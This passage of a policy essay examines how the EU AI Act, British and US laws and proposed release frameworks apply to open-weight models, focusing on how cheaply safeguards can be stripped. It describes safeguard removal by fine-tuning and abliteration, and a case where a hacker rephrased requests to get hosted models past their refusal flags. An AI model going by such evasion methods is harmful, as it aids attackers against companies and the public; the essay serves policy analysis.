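The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for developers. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations (additions and multiplications). The developer must document how it built the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

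Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let people use, modify and share the model for free. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that charging for commercial use under a second licence forfeits the exemption. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also forfeits it, unless the developer does so strictly for security. A developer could therefore check downloaders' identities for security and keep the exemption. Llama probably doesn't qualify, because Meta requires the very largest companies to get a separate licence.

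The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them for misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and loss of human control among the risks developers must address.

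The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on these rules that a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. This makes sense for open-weight models because other people can remove those safeguards. The guidelines also require developers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as a model is in use, which is much harder once people have downloaded it.

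The number of operations also determines which models are exempt from the safety duties. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 8 billion weights took about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The models people modify most are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are likely to fall between the two thresholds, where the EU requires paperwork from the developer but no tests for misuse.

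Some much larger models could fall below the systemic-risk threshold too. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion for each token. A model like that reaches 10²⁵ operations only after about 42 trillion tokens of training. The Commission could still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it would have to make that decision itself.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An order restricting a model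 wouldn't reach copies that people already had.

### Why removing safeguards falls below the EU's threshold

The AI Act applies to whoever counts as a model's "provider". According to the European Commission's FAQ, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold this high to spare ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents.

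People who remove safeguards use far less computation than that. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about as much computation per token as the original training did, so comparing the number of tokens is enough. The table does this for the kinds of fine-tuning researchers have tested, assuming that each harmful example is 1,000 tokens long.

| Modification | Tokens used | One third of original training | Times below the threshold |
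|---|---|---|---|
| 51 harmful examples, repeated ten times, on a Llama 3 model | 0.5 million | 5 trillion | About 10 million |
| 9,000 harmful examples, repeated three times, on a Llama 3.1 model | 27 million | 5 trillion | About 185,000 |
| Teaching the *Deep Ignorance* models the biology that researchers had filtered out | 305 million | 183 billion | About 600 |

Abliteration and merging use even less computation, because they involve no training.

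The Commission has set fixed thresholds for cases where nobody outside the company knows how much computation the original training took. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives them as one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at an estimated $1,200. If a data-centre chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that buys roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about a fortieth of the lower threshold and less than a three-thousandth of the higher one. Reaching the lower threshold would cost about $46,000 at the same rate. A group that trained a model in new harmful skills might spend that much, but somebody who only wanted to remove the refusals would not need to.

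A modifier who crossed the threshold might still not have to restore any safeguards. For most models, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, so the main task would be to document the changes and the new training data. Modifying a model with systemic risk can bring heavier duties, including notifying the Commission.

Many hobbyists may be outside the rules for another reason, which is that supplying a model, whether free or paid, counts under the Act only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". That could cover the AI service that commissioned the modified Mistral model, but probably not a person who uploads abliterated models for fun.

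The one-third rule measures computation, although the Commission's underlying concern is how much a modification changes the model. Tse and colleagues write that a modifier becomes the provider by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals can greatly increase the risk while taking almost no computation. The one-third figure is only "indicative" and the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Commission could argue that a particular model with its safeguards removed deserves different treatment. The Commission would also have to find the modifier, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

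### Laws against tools for making abuse images

Laws against particular harms apply regardless of how much computation somebody used. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, an EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Consent to intimate images must be explicit and specific. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make banned images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

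A provider can stay within the law by building in adequate technical safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. It isn't clear what "adequate" means for an image generator whose safeguards anyone can remove after downloading it. The ban covers AI systems, which usually means a model together with the software that makes it usable. It should therefore apply more clearly to a public demonstration that undresses people on request than to a file of weights. Most of the models AI Forensics tested from Hugging Face's demonstrations complied with such requests, so the Commission and national authorities should easily find a test case. The ban also forbids people to use a system for this purpose, but that rule remains difficult to enforce against someone working offline.

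Britain has taken a more direct route with the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool intended for producing child sexual abuse images. The government later added a way for authorised organisations to test legally whether models can produce such images.

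The possession offence matters most for offline use. Police who seize a computer would no longer have to show that its owner had made an illegal image with the tool, because having the tool would be enough. The offence would also cover small add-on files that adapt an ordinary image generator for abuse, but not the generator itself. Police would still need a reason to search the computer.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They can make this request without knowing who made the image or with which model. But the Act doesn't forbid sharing a model that makes fake nudes, or making such images offline without publishing or threatening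 to publish them.

### American policy since 2024

The United States has no general rule on releasing weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). At the time, an executive order required developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

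By 2026 the debate had shifted from open weights in general to Chinese open weights. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, reports circulated that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors, without a blanket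 ban.

On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, the chairs of two House committees published the most detailed official case so far against Chinese models. Their main worry is dependence on the models. They compare them to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to replace, and say a model is harder to trace because people can rename it and build it into other products. Their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI models inside products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

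The chairs also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for "a few thousand dollars in compute", which is somewhat above Vonk's estimate. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not prevent this, because it restricts American buyers rather than attackers. American purchasing rules also would not have stopped the attack that the report gives as an example. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

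Since January 2025, Z.ai, which the report calls Zhipu, has been on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. Zhou's statement that Washington had taken no such action by October refers only to new listings over the alleged copying of American models. The list mainly restricts what American companies may export to Z.ai. It didn't prevent Hugging Face from downloading GLM-5.2 and using it to investigate a break-in.

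### Rules that apply before release

Since so little works after download, some people want rules for the decision to release. Z.ai set an early example in August 2026, when it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks and gave selected partners access to the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that Wagner knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

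Z.ai had good reason to be cautious, because in its own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4 per cent, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is certain to come with a downloaded copy, and the published model's safeguards turned out to be weak. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the full weights.

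The delay may still have helped defenders, because partners with early access could look for flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers had the model. But two weeks is a short time for that, and a head start doesn't protect against flaws that come to light afterwards. Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox all relied on fixes that Mozilla published after the GLM-5.3 weights were available.

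A delay can also lead a developer to cancel a release. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, propose rules for making that decision. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if people strip or maliciously retrain the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
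| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance, for example on biological weapons | Suspend the release |

One proposal is to require a wider margin of safety for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A provider can host a somewhat dangerous model because its filters and monitoring reduce the risk. An open-weight model would therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, and its developer would judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. That requires worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. The margin would also depend on how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once hospitals and banks have better defences.

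The framework gives no numbers for how much wider the margin should be, and leaves the judgement largely to a developer with a commercial interest in releasing. It also doesn't address what happens when a staged release ends. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but once Z.ai published the full weights, the model was as freely available as any in the green zone. Staging can prevent more than a few weeks' worth of misuse only if some models stop at an earlier stage.

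Toh and Jain propose three tiers of release: anyone could download models made for education, more capable models would require registration, and the weights of the most capable would stay private. Regulators would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, how independently it can act, its intended field and its safety record. If these criteria indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer couldn't get a lower tier for a powerful model by labelling it educational.

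One of Toh and Jain's rules may be stricter than they intend. If testers have shown that a model's safeguards can be removed, the rule would have regulators give it the narrowest access its tier allows or provisionally move it up a tier. Hossain and colleagues made all 21 of the small models they attacked substantially harmful, so the rule could apply to practically every open-weight chat model, including those that Toh and Jain want students to have. The rule would probably need to exempt models too weak to do much damage without their safeguards.

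### Whether to restrict open weights

The first argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release. Toh and Jain add that a safety evaluation covers only the model the developer tested, but people will use many modified versions that nobody has evaluated. The more capable the original, the more those versions can do. They accept that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk for weak models, but they think the risk is too great for the most capable ones, because the developer would have no way to respond if something went wrong.

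The strength of this argument depends partly on marginal risk, since withholding a model achieves little if similar ones are already public, and partly on how well hosted models keep attackers out. Uren describes a hacker who claimed to be doing authorised security work and used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time milder wording got the work done. Investigators identified the hacker from a CV stored on the same server as the attack files. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving defences.

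The case is weaker evidence against restriction than it looks, because each of those ten flags gave the providers a chance to investigate that they would not have had with an open-weight model. Uren himself expects the same hacker could now manage with a model running at home.

Opponents of restriction also worry that it would concentrate power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them, as happened in June 2026 when an American export order took Claude Fable 5 away from every user. A hospital in Brazil could have kept using an open-weight model it had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let smaller companies compete, let poorer countries adapt models to their own languages, and let outsiders check developers' claims. Safety research also needs open weights. Arditi and colleagues, for example,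 couldn't have found the direction behind refusal without them.

Defenders want capable models they can run privately, as Hugging Face did in July. A restriction could exempt them, for example by giving approved security teams the weights, but someone would have to decide which teams to approve. Large companies would probably be approved first. The maintainers of small open-source projects, whose code many of those companies use, might wait a long time.

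In July 2026 the American and British safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. Early results like these suggested to some observers that the alarm about open weights was exaggerated, but a month later GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

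No country can restrict releases elsewhere, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Raschka's lags, 93 days for the best Chinese open-weight model and 177 for the best American one, can be used to estimate what one country could achieve alone. If only the United States had banned open-weight releases, the best model available to attackers would have been the same. If only China had banned them, attackers would have been 84 days further behind. If both countries banned them from now on, the gap would grow by about a day every day until a developer in a third country caught up, although every model already published would remain in circulation.

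China could impose such a restriction. In July, policy analysts told Shen (*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026) that China might soon change its rules. The House committee chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Fedasiuk (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026) expects that China's most powerful models won't remain free to download. Beijing might act more for commercial or strategic advantage than to prevent misuse, but the effect on attackers would be much the same. It had not imposed a restriction by 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule.
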